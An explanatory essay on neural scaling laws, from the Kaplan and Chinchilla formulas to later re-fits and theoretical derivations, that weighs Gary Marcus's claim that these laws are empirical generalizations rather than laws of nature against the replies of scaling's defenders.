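# Gary Marcus's argument that AI scaling laws are not laws of nature

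## What a neural scaling law says

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's error from its size, the amount of data it learned from and the computation used to train it. Researchers obtain the formula by training many small networks and fitting a curve to the results. OpenAI researchers published the best-known early version for language models in 2020, and developers have since used such formulas to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that the formulas are empirical generalizations that may stop holding, not physical laws. They also predict only the network's error, which is less than most public discussion of "scaling" suggests.

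### Pretraining, loss and compute

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes those probabilities from its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model over billions or trillions of tokens of text. At each token, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, since anything that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

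Loss is the model's score on this prediction task, and lower is better. The score for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the loss is the average of these scores. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on it, and a model that gave it one percent scores 4.6. An untrained model that guesses evenly among 50,000 possible tokens scores about 10.8. The loss cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable. The loss that would remain with unlimited size and data is called the irreducible loss. Some researchers quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, the same uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

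Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. Increasing the parameters tenfold takes ten times the compute, and increasing the tokens tenfold as well takes a hundred times.

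After pretraining, a model goes through post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. Jared Kaplan was the first author of the 2020 scaling paper and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic.

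### The power law

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Written for loss and size, it is $L = kN^{-\alpha}$, where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log L = \log k - \alpha \log N,$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. On logarithmic axes equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one million parameters to ten million is as long as the step from one billion to ten billion. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, defines scaling laws in just these terms: loss falls predictably with model size, dataset size and compute, along a line that is straight on a log-log plot. The same data on ordinary axes would show a steep drop and then a long, nearly flat tail.

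Only part of the full curve is straight. Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review* describes a curve that starts at the loss of random guessing, then follows a power law, then flattens at the irreducible loss. Fitting a line to the middle stretch does not show where the plateau begins.

### What OpenAI measured in 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the network design behind most of today's language models, on text from about 20 million web documents. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They varied one factor while keeping the others ample, and measured loss on text the models had not seen.

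Each factor gave a power law. When size was the bottleneck, the fit was

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}.$$

The exponent 0.076 means that ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.74 for 150 million parameters, 2.30 for 1.5 billion and 1.93 for 15 billion. The last figure is an extrapolation to ten times the size of the largest model in the experiment. The exponent for data was 0.095 (a cut of about 20% for each tenfold increase), and the exponent for compute, divided as well as possible between model size and data, was 0.050 (about 11%). Because the exponents are small, halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times the parameters or about a million times the compute.

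The trends were strikingly regular. The size trend held over six orders of magnitude and the compute trend over eight. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that one might read the relations as analogues of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to most details of its molecules.

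They also wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, and that without one it was hard to tell when to trust them. Theorists have since proposed several explanations. The constant $8.8 \times 10^{13}$ depends on how the text is split into tokens and so does "not have a fundamental meaning". Although they saw no bend in the lines, they said that the trends "must eventually level off", because the formula above falls toward zero as size grows and the loss on real text cannot reach zero.

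"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimated where its laws would contradict each other. Its recipe for spending compute added data slowly, so the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the loss attainable with so little data. The two predictions crossed at about $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and a loss of 1.7, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. At least one of the laws had to fail at or before that point.

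### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

The symbols stand for the following:

- $L$ is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.
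- $E$ is the irreducible loss.
- $A/N^{a}$ is the penalty for finite size. Even a perfectly trained network of $N$ parameters predicts worse than an ideal predictor would.
- $B/D^{b}$ is the penalty for finite training, since the model sees only $D$ tokens and takes only so many correction steps.
- $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly they shrink.

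The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. For a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both size and data by ten, which requires a hundred times the compute, reduces the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086 and the predicted loss to about 1.81.

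The total loss has dropped by 6%, but the part that training can remove has halved, from 0.247 to 0.124. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, bringing the total loss to about 1.75. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the removable part might be the more meaningful measure. They also suggested that even a small decrease in it could accompany a large improvement in quality, which the formula does not measure.

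Hoffmann and colleagues' results changed the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Under the 2020 laws, the best use of ten times the compute was to make the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The large models of the day had followed the older advice. Gopher, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. To test their finding, the team used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data (the 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens in the calculation above). Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

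This was a success for extrapolation, since Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest budget, $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, used in one of the three methods behind the advice. The advice also corrected an earlier extrapolation that had looked just as good. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the earlier error to the training schedule. The 2020 experiments used one schedule for runs of every length, which overstated the loss of models trained on less data and contributed to the conclusion that size should grow faster than data. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attributed most of the error to the earlier team's parameter count, which left out the table that turns tokens into numbers (a large share of a small model), together with the small scale of the team's models and the missing floor term.

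Chinchilla's own constants did not survive intact either. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit turned out to be off for two reasons. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by around 13% for a typical dataset, and the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values, which the Chinchilla team confirmed. The new constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $a = 0.3478$ and $b = 0.3658$. Both versions of the formula appear here for the same two training runs:

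| Constants | Floor $E$ | Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2022 | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Before rounding, the two predictions differ by about 0.04 for the smaller run and about 0.07 for a run with a hundred times the compute. For the larger run, the published constants give a loss of 1.81, which is about equal to the re-fit's floor, a loss that no amount of compute would beat.

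The advice on dividing compute has held up better than the constants. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used. That ratio minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute, but a developer who expects heavy use of a model may prefer a smaller one trained for much longer, because it is cheaper to run. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, report that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each change the resulting scaling law.

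### Three relations that share a name

People use "scaling" for at least three relations, and only one of them is a scaling law in the strict sense.

The **compute-to-loss** relation described so far assumes a fixed kind of training text and a fixed training recipe. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that clear laws exist only between parameters, the amount of data from one fixed distribution, and loss on that same distribution. The industry has extended the word "scaling" to cover better data, reinforcement learning and inference-time scaling (using more compute on each question after training). These methods may well work, but the Chinchilla formula has no term for them.

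**Loss to capability** is the relationship between a model's loss and its performance on tasks that people care about, which Kaplan and colleagues left open in 2020. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and won on most MMLU subjects, yet it scored lower on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that average loss follows a smooth curve, while individual tasks may improve, plateau or get worse with scale. It also tests the usual S-shaped curve for predicting accuracy from loss on 66 tasks. Even when given the true loss, the curve's errors were about four times as large on model families outside the data used to fit it. One reason loss and task performance are only loosely connected is that most web text contains little advanced mathematics, so a model can get much better at predicting web text without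 getting much better at proofs.

Most charts of AI progress plot capability against calendar date, which is not an input to any scaling law. Progress per year depends on how fast companies add compute and how fast they improve their methods, and better methods change the constants in the law. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated the effect of better methods from small experiments with public methods. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better datasets made training 12 times more compute-efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more so. Charts of loss can also show calendar trends. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's loss against release date instead of compute.

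The same looseness affects the claim that scaling has "broken down", which can mean any of these:

- The loss bends away from the line, even after one subtracts the irreducible part and plots the rest on logarithmic axes.
- The loss stays on the line, but scores on useful tasks stop rising.
- Scores still rise, but so slowly that the money would do more good elsewhere.
- One of these problems persists even when developers switch to better or synthetic data.
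- Extra compute no longer helps anywhere, whether in pretraining, in models trained to reason at length or in models that act as agents.
- Nothing that developers can scale up in the next two or three years will impress investors enough to pay for the next generation of computing clusters, at around $100 billion.

Only a bend in the loss curve would show that a scaling law had failed, and testing for one requires loss measurements from runs of different sizes on comparable data. A disappointing product launch is evidence about task scores or costs, not loss. A jump on a benchmark doesn't show that scaling still works either, since the jump may come from post-training and have no bearing on loss.

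## Marcus's argument and what follows from it

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, first set out his argument in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He spent most of the essay arguing for hybrid systems, which would combine neural networks with the rule-based manipulation of symbols used in ordinary software. In the few paragraphs on scaling, he wrote that the laws "aren't universal laws like gravity" and might not hold forever. He compared them with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He also objected that Kaplan and colleagues had measured word prediction, which he considered well short of comprehension.

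Marcus has since put the argument more strongly. In March 2024 he graded the essay line by line in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked the remark about gravity "still true". That November, in *A new AI scaling law shell game*, he called the laws "empirical generalizations, not physical laws" and predicted that the newer laws would "eventually run out", as he thought the original ones already had. By February 2025, when he reprinted the 2022 paragraphs in a Fortune essay, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, he was writing that pure scaling had failed.

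These texts contain four separate claims:

1. The scaling laws are empirical generalizations.
2. They will therefore run out.
3. They measure word prediction and not comprehension, so nothing guarantees that scaling will cure weak reasoning or hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).
4. The word "scaling" has slid from a precise prediction to a vague hope.

Marcus tends to run them together, but a reader can accept the first and reject the second.

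### The laws are empirical

Hardly anyone disputes this. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no solid theory of their results, Weng calls scaling laws "empirical findings", and Marcus quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, making the same point.

The contrast with gravity is less sharp than it sounds, though. Newton's law of gravitation also rests on observation, and it also fails in some cases. Mercury's orbit, for example, drifts slightly from the path it predicts. But physicists have a deeper theory, general relativity, which they can use to work out where Newton's law will fail and by how much. Likewise, the ideal gas law, the analogy that Kaplan and colleagues chose, breaks down when a gas is so dense or cold that the size of the molecules and the attraction between them matter, and engineers know roughly where that happens. There is no comparably established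 theory for the loss of a language model, so a forecaster has to pick the shape of the curve from the data, and more than one shape often fits.

The Chinchilla formula shows how much can depend on the choice. With its published constants, it gives a loss of 1.937 for a model of Chinchilla's size and data, and 1.814 for a run with a hundred times the compute. A pure power law, with no floor, can pass through both points exactly. The two curves then look like this:

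| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Pure power law | Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 10,000 | 1.70 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.59 | 1.72 |

Halfway between the two shared points, the curves differ by about 0.01. That is less than the gap between Chinchilla's published constants and the later re-fit, so a researcher with data from this range would struggle to tell the curves apart. When the curves are extended by another factor of 10,000 in compute, they differ by 0.13. The power law falls below 1.69, the lowest possible loss under the formula, after only about 140 times more compute.

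So the first claim matters in practice. A good fit supports predictions near the data, but it supports them less the further they are from it. Those distant predictions could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. For example, someone who trusted the formula with the floor would be too pessimistic if the true floor were lower.

### Whether they must run out

A regularity does not necessarily end just because it is empirical, as two rules about planetary orbits show. Johannes Kepler found in 1619 that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. He fitted this power law to six planets, and nobody could explain it until Newton did in 1687. The gaps between successive orbits roughly double under the Titius–Bode rule, which dates from the eighteenth century and fitted the same six planets. Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, fitted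 both rules. Neptune, discovered in 1846, fits Kepler's law but lies at about 30 times the earth's distance from the sun, not the 39 times that the Titius–Bode rule predicted.

The second claim follows from the first only if there is a reason for this particular trend to stop. Marcus gives one in *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, also from November 2024, where he writes that the laws held for a period "when there was enough fresh data and compute". He adds that nobody has shown that synthetic data, meaning text written by models, could sustain scaling indefinitely.

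This is a good reason, but a shortage of inputs would not make the formula wrong. If developers could find no more than the 1.4 trillion tokens on which Chinchilla trained, the data penalty would stay at 0.163 however large the model became, and the loss could never fall below about 1.85. Progress from adding parameters would stall, as the formula predicts. The formula does not cover repeated or synthetic text, which behaves differently from fresh text, so Marcus's argument is stronger there.

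How soon a shortage of text would limit developers depends partly on how much usable text remains, which Marcus does not estimate in these posts. It also depends on quality. The twelvefold gain in efficiency that Patel and Han attribute to better datasets came partly from new ways of extracting and filtering text, so developers can improve models without a matching increase in the number of tokens. This is weak evidence about the largest models, because the biggest runs in the experiment used $10^{19}$ operations, and Chinchilla used around 60,000 times as many.

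Marcus also cites signs that the slowdown had already begun. In April 2024, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he plotted successive OpenAI models' scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions. He found large jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then little change from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. He acknowledged that scores near 100% have little room to rise, so he added a second measure, the New York Times word puzzle Connections. Models were still far from a perfect score on it, and he found the same pattern.

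The larger weakness is that Marcus compared models by release rather than by compute, and OpenAI had not said that GPT-4 Turbo used more compute than GPT-4. He suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5. If it was a cheaper version of GPT-4, its flat score is not evidence about the returns to scale. The comparison also covered only 13 months, whereas nearly three years separated GPT-3 and GPT-4.

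In November 2024 Marcus declared the matter settled in *CONFIRMED: LLMs have indeed reached a point of diminishing returns*. His evidence was a podcast remark by the investor Marc Andreessen and a journalist's report that Orion, OpenAI's forthcoming model, showed slowing improvement. The next day he added what he called "obviously just a rumor" about a second company. The reports may well have been accurate, but they described how capable the models seemed, and none gave a loss value.

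"Diminishing returns" is in any case a poor description of a broken scaling law, because scaling laws already describe diminishing returns. The pseudonymous writer gwern made this point that month in a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, saying that researchers had already quantified the severe diminishing returns and were using the power laws to plan their models. An example in Marcus's Fortune essay has the same problem. He notes that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still made elementary mistakes. For a model like Chinchilla, 15 times the compute would lower the predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.85, removing a third of the loss that training can remove. There is no reason to expect an improvement of that size to eliminate mistakes, so the remaining mistakes are not evidence against the formula. Evidence for the second claim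 would have to show loss falling more slowly than the formula predicts, but Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that loss on OpenAI's own test has fallen faster since February 2026.

### The comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law is a fair comparison in one respect, because no physical principle required it to continue. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed a trend in 1965 and extended it. In 2022 Marcus wrote that the trend had held for decades and had arguably begun to slow about ten years earlier.

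The obvious answer is that the decades when Moore's law held matter more than its ending. By Marcus's own dating, the trend lasted more than 45 years, and forty years of doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors by about a million. Someone who refused to plan on Moore's law in 1975 because it was only an observation would have been wrong about computers for most of a career, despite being right about the law's status. The comparison supports the claim that AI scaling can end, but it doesn't help predict whether it will end soon, which is what an investor or a government needs to know.

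But Moore's law is also a favorable example for the defenders, because people remember it for having lasted. The same shrinking of transistors raised processor clock speeds for decades, until they nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. A forecaster in 2000 could not have told from the two curves alone which would last longer, but engineers could study the physical bottleneck that made the difference.

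The analogy also mixes two kinds of trend. Moore's law plots transistors against calendar time, and it continued partly because chipmakers used it as a schedule and spent what was needed to meet it. It is therefore more like the charts of AI capability by year than the Chinchilla formula, which would still be true if companies stopped building larger models. The yearly trend in capability can slow because companies run short of money, even if every scaling law holds.

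### Word prediction and comprehension

Marcus's third claim is that even if loss keeps falling exactly as predicted, nobody has given a principled reason to think that hallucination and bad reasoning will go away. His 2022 essay includes an example that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis got from GPT-3. They described a thirsty person who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and cannot smell it because of a cold. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. The continuation is fluent and reads like a plausible story about poison, so a model can score well on predicting text without understanding that the drink is harmless. Marcus also cited studies from DeepMind and Google in which larger models became more fluent without becoming more truthful.

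In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish the weak scaling hypothesis, that a model's error falls as a power law of compute, from the strong scaling hypothesis, that new cognitive abilities emerge as the error falls. An idea about compression links the two: to predict text very well, a network has to find compact regularities behind it, and the most compact ones describe the world that the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended this view. Pachocki, his successor, holds a similar one, and writes that most techniques in modern AI are ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

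Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the weak hypothesis is falsifiable but uninteresting by itself, because few people care about the loss for its own sake. They consider the strong hypothesis interesting but, in its current form, unfalsifiable. Its supporters describe emergent abilities as sudden and unpredictable, so they never say in advance which ability will appear at which scale, and no result can count against the hypothesis.

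Some of the suddenness may also come from the choice of test. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, a grader accepts it only if every token is right, and errors are independent. A model that gets 80% of tokens right then scores about 11%. At 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The score rises sharply even though per-token accuracy improves smoothly. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues in which apparent jumps in arithmetic disappeared when the metric changed.

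The charge of unfalsifiability applies to Marcus too. "Genuine comprehension" has no agreed test, and he distrusts the existing ones. In April 2024 he wrote that language models could get top scores on every existing benchmark and still have a long way to go. That may be true, but it means no score would show he was wrong.

Whether performance on a given task follows a predictable curve as the loss falls is a narrower question and easier to test. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-analysed existing results on 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped abruptly, showed no trend or was too noisy to judge. Small changes to the experimental setup could turn one pattern into another.

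This supports Marcus on the point that matters most for forecasting, because predicting loss isn't enough to predict any particular skill. It doesn't show that skills fail to improve, since the analysis counts a task as unpredictable even when models learn it in an abrupt jump. Average performance across many tasks may also be more predictable than performance on a single task, and Kaplan still considers loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

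*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss therefore seems to miss much of what models can do, as Marcus said. But the comparison also implies that other methods, such as reinforcement learning, may reduce weaknesses that pretraining leaves in place.

That matters because the third claim has a modest version and a bolder one. The modest version, that falling loss does not guarantee reliable reasoning, is correct. The bolder version is that systems of this kind will never be reliable, however much their makers scale them. Marcus bases the bolder version on the premise that there is "no principled solution to hallucinations" in systems that work with the statistics of language and have no explicit representation of facts. This premise about architecture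 may be right, but it doesn't follow from anything about scaling laws, and people who think that networks learn such representations during training reject it.

### What "scaling" has come to mean

Marcus wrote the "shell game" post after Nadella described a new scaling law for inference-time compute. He argued that the industry had quietly replaced one law with three, for pretraining, post-training and time spent on each question. "Law" had once meant a near-exact forecast of a model's performance from its data and compute. By late 2024, Marcus wrote, it meant little more than "I think it will get better, not sure how much".

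Marcus is right that the meaning of "scaling" has widened. The Chinchilla formula has fitted constants, so its predictions are precise enough to be wrong in the second decimal place. The claim that longer reasoning gives better answers had no comparable formula. OpenAI's own results for o1, its first model trained to reason at length, showed gains on some kinds of problem and not on others. If "scaling works" means that at least one of three methods is still producing gains somewhere, the claim is very hard to refute.

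But his account of the earlier period is too generous. The laws of 2020 and 2022 predicted only loss, and using them to forecast performance on law exams or in customer service was always a guess, even when companies spent billions on it. The laws also did not predict exponential improvement, as Marcus says they did. Under a power law, compute has to grow exponentially to keep the loss falling by a constant percentage. The broader claim about what models would be able to do was vague from the start, and the main change by 2024 was that people had stopped treating the laws as proof of it.

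Switching methods when returns fall is also ordinary engineering, but Marcus argued in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, from early 2025, that the need for inference-time methods supported his call for new techniques. This is reasonable if his target was the belief that bigger models alone would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He described his target that way again in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, in December 2025. But the claim that scaling laws will run out is a separate one, and evidence against that belief does not automatically support it. In the early 2025 post, Marcus also conceded that his original essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work.

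### Cost and reliability

Marcus has since shifted his emphasis to money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November 2026, he argues, without discussing scaling laws, that companies use similar methods on similar data, so none can keep a lead, prices fall and the companies remain unprofitable. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models cost $10 billion to develop. He accepts that the systems may be getting more reliable, but doubts that they are improving fast enough to justify the investment. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

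This argument does not depend on the scaling laws failing. Under the Chinchilla constants, a developer needs a hundred times the compute to halve the removable part of the loss. If competitors can do the same and customers won't pay much more for the result, the spending may never pay off, even if the loss falls exactly as the scaling law predicts. Whether it does depends on prices, the cost of compute and what customers would pay for a better model, none of which appears in a scaling law.

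Marcus's position on reasoning has narrowed. Nine days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing". The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Marcus stressed that Alpöge, a mathematician, had guided the work for months, and that it relied on the proof checker Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubts that the success will carry over to medicine, business or robotics, because few other fields have comparable resources. This fits his 2024 guess that inference-time methods would work best in closed domains such as mathematics, where developers can generate plenty of reliable training data. In 2022 he had made a much broader claim, listing reasoning in general among the things on which scaling was starting to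 falter. The post does not mention OpenAI's record of its pretraining losses, which appeared the same day.

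## How defenders of scaling reply

Most defenders of scaling accept Marcus's view that the scaling formulas are not laws of nature, but deny that this gives any reason to expect progress from scaling to end. Some theorists think his view is becoming outdated, because they have begun to derive the formulas from more basic facts. Other defenders rely little on the formulas and point instead to mistakes that newer models no longer make, and to new methods that kept progress going when an old one slowed.

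### Accepting that the laws are empirical

In his *Ignite Keynote* that November, Nadella (2024) said that the scaling laws "are not physical laws" but empirical observations that hold true, as Moore's law did for a long time. He welcomed the skepticism because he thought it would push engineers toward better model designs, data and computer systems. He then described inference-time compute as a new scaling law, and did not say that the trend was ending.

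Marcus took this as vindication. According to New Savanna's *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* (2024), he placed Nadella in the last of three stages in the reception of a new truth: ridicule, opposition, and acceptance as though everyone had always known it. In another post, Marcus described Nadella as "publicly acknowledging diminishing returns". In his remarks on scaling, Nadella accepted that the laws are empirical but did not say that returns were diminishing.

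The case for Nadella's position is ordinary induction. A regularity that has held over many orders of magnitude of compute deserves some trust, at least for predictions just beyond the data, as Kepler's law did before Newton explained it.

Nadella introduced scaling laws by saying that AI performance was now doubling about every six months. The long record of the loss formulas is not evidence for that figure, because scaling laws do not include time as a variable.

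Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had made a bolder claim in July 2024. Slashdot's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott Thinks LLM 'Scaling Laws' Will Hold Despite Criticism* quotes him as saying "we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale-up". This is wrong for loss, since the power laws themselves describe diminishing returns. Scott also said that one can sample the trend only every couple of years. That is a fair reason not to treat a year without visible progress as evidence that scaling has stopped working, but it also means that the two or three samples available can't establish an exponential.

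Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used stronger language than Nadella in the same month. In an interview with Garry Tan for Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, he recalled that OpenAI's early results felt like discovering "a new square in the periodic table", a phrase he seems to credit to Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator. He also spoke of a "religious level of belief" that the improvement would not stop.

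Altman was describing how the results felt, although his comparison, taken literally, makes scaling a permanent fact about nature. He added that OpenAI did not understand all the details then and still doesn't, and he acknowledged that progress could stall unexpectedly. In a later conversation with Tan, transcribed by The Singju Post, he used the same comparison for reasoning models, which he presented as something new for startups to build with.

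The periodic table is a better analogy for the modest position than for the grand one. Dmitri Mendeleev published it in 1869 without being able to explain the pattern, but he used its gaps to predict elements that chemists later found. Physicists explained the pattern decades later with quantum theory.

### Deriving the exponent from text

A theory would tell forecasters more than a longer record could, because it would show what the trend depends on. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, present the first one that predicts a scaling exponent for real language models trained on real text. It covers the case in which the model is large enough, and only the amount of text holds it back. The exponent in question is the $b$ of the Chinchilla formula. The derivation has four steps:

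1. **Correlation.** Seeing "Paris" makes "France" more likely a few tokens later, and slightly more likely a hundred tokens later. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ places apart, compared with chance. The strength of the correlation falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.
2. **Horizon.** Counts from a sample of $D$ tokens contain random noise of a size proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. A model can't learn a correlation that is weaker than the noise. Setting $n^{-\beta}$ equal to $D^{-1/2}$ gives the greatest distance at which context is useful, $n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
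3. **Value of context.** The more preceding tokens a reader knows, the less uncertain the next one is. This uncertainty falls toward its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$.
4. **Loss.** If the model makes good use of everything within the horizon, the loss that remains above the floor is proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which is $D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$. The exponent is therefore $b = \gamma/(2\beta)$.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are $\beta = 0.88$ and $\gamma = 0.325$, which give an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should make the horizon 3.7 times longer and cut the removable loss by 35%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the values are 0.94 and 0.265, and the exponent is 0.141.

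Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. Models in the style of GPT-2 matched the predicted slope on both datasets. Models in the style of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, matched it on TinyStories, the only dataset the team reports testing them on. As a stricter check, the team plotted a separate loss curve for each context length and rescaled the curves using only $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The rescaled curves fell almost on top of one another.

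The team didn't adjust any parameters to fit the learning curves, which is a real advance on curve fitting. But the prediction still depends somewhat on neural networks. Counting can't measure the uncertainty left after a long context, because most long contexts occur only once, so the team took $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, after checking that different designs gave similar values. This means they predicted how loss falls with more data partly from how it falls with longer context.

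The tests also covered a narrow range. The horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas the largest commercial models handle contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses only the rate for shorter distances. If the theory is right, the exponent should change once there is enough text for a model to use context beyond that distance, and nobody could have predicted that change from the straight part of the loss curve.

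### Competing theories

Other theorists locate the cause in the network. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper, propose that three mechanisms fix the exponents whatever the text:

- **Training time.** The last step of a language model, called softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the corrections to the parameters shrink, and the removable loss falls as training time to the power $-1/3$.
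- **Width.** A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart. The resulting interference shrinks in proportion to the width of the layers.
- **Depth.** Most layers do similar work, so adding layers averages out their errors. This part of the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of layers.

If compute is divided in the best way, the removable loss then falls as compute to the power $-1/6$. A hundred times the compute would cut it by 54%, close to the halving that Chinchilla's published constants imply. Better data or a better design would change only the constants that multiply each term. Liu and Gore call this universality, a term from physics, where very different systems can share the same exponents near a phase transition. They say the hypothesis needs more verification.

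The best evidence that scaling laws don't come purely from the structure of text is an experiment on random walks. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained a small transformer to predict the next step of a walker moving at random through a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Although the data contained no power laws, the loss followed a power law in both the amount of data and the size of the model. For the amount of data, the power law fitted the loss with about one twenty-fourth of the squared error of an exponential curve.

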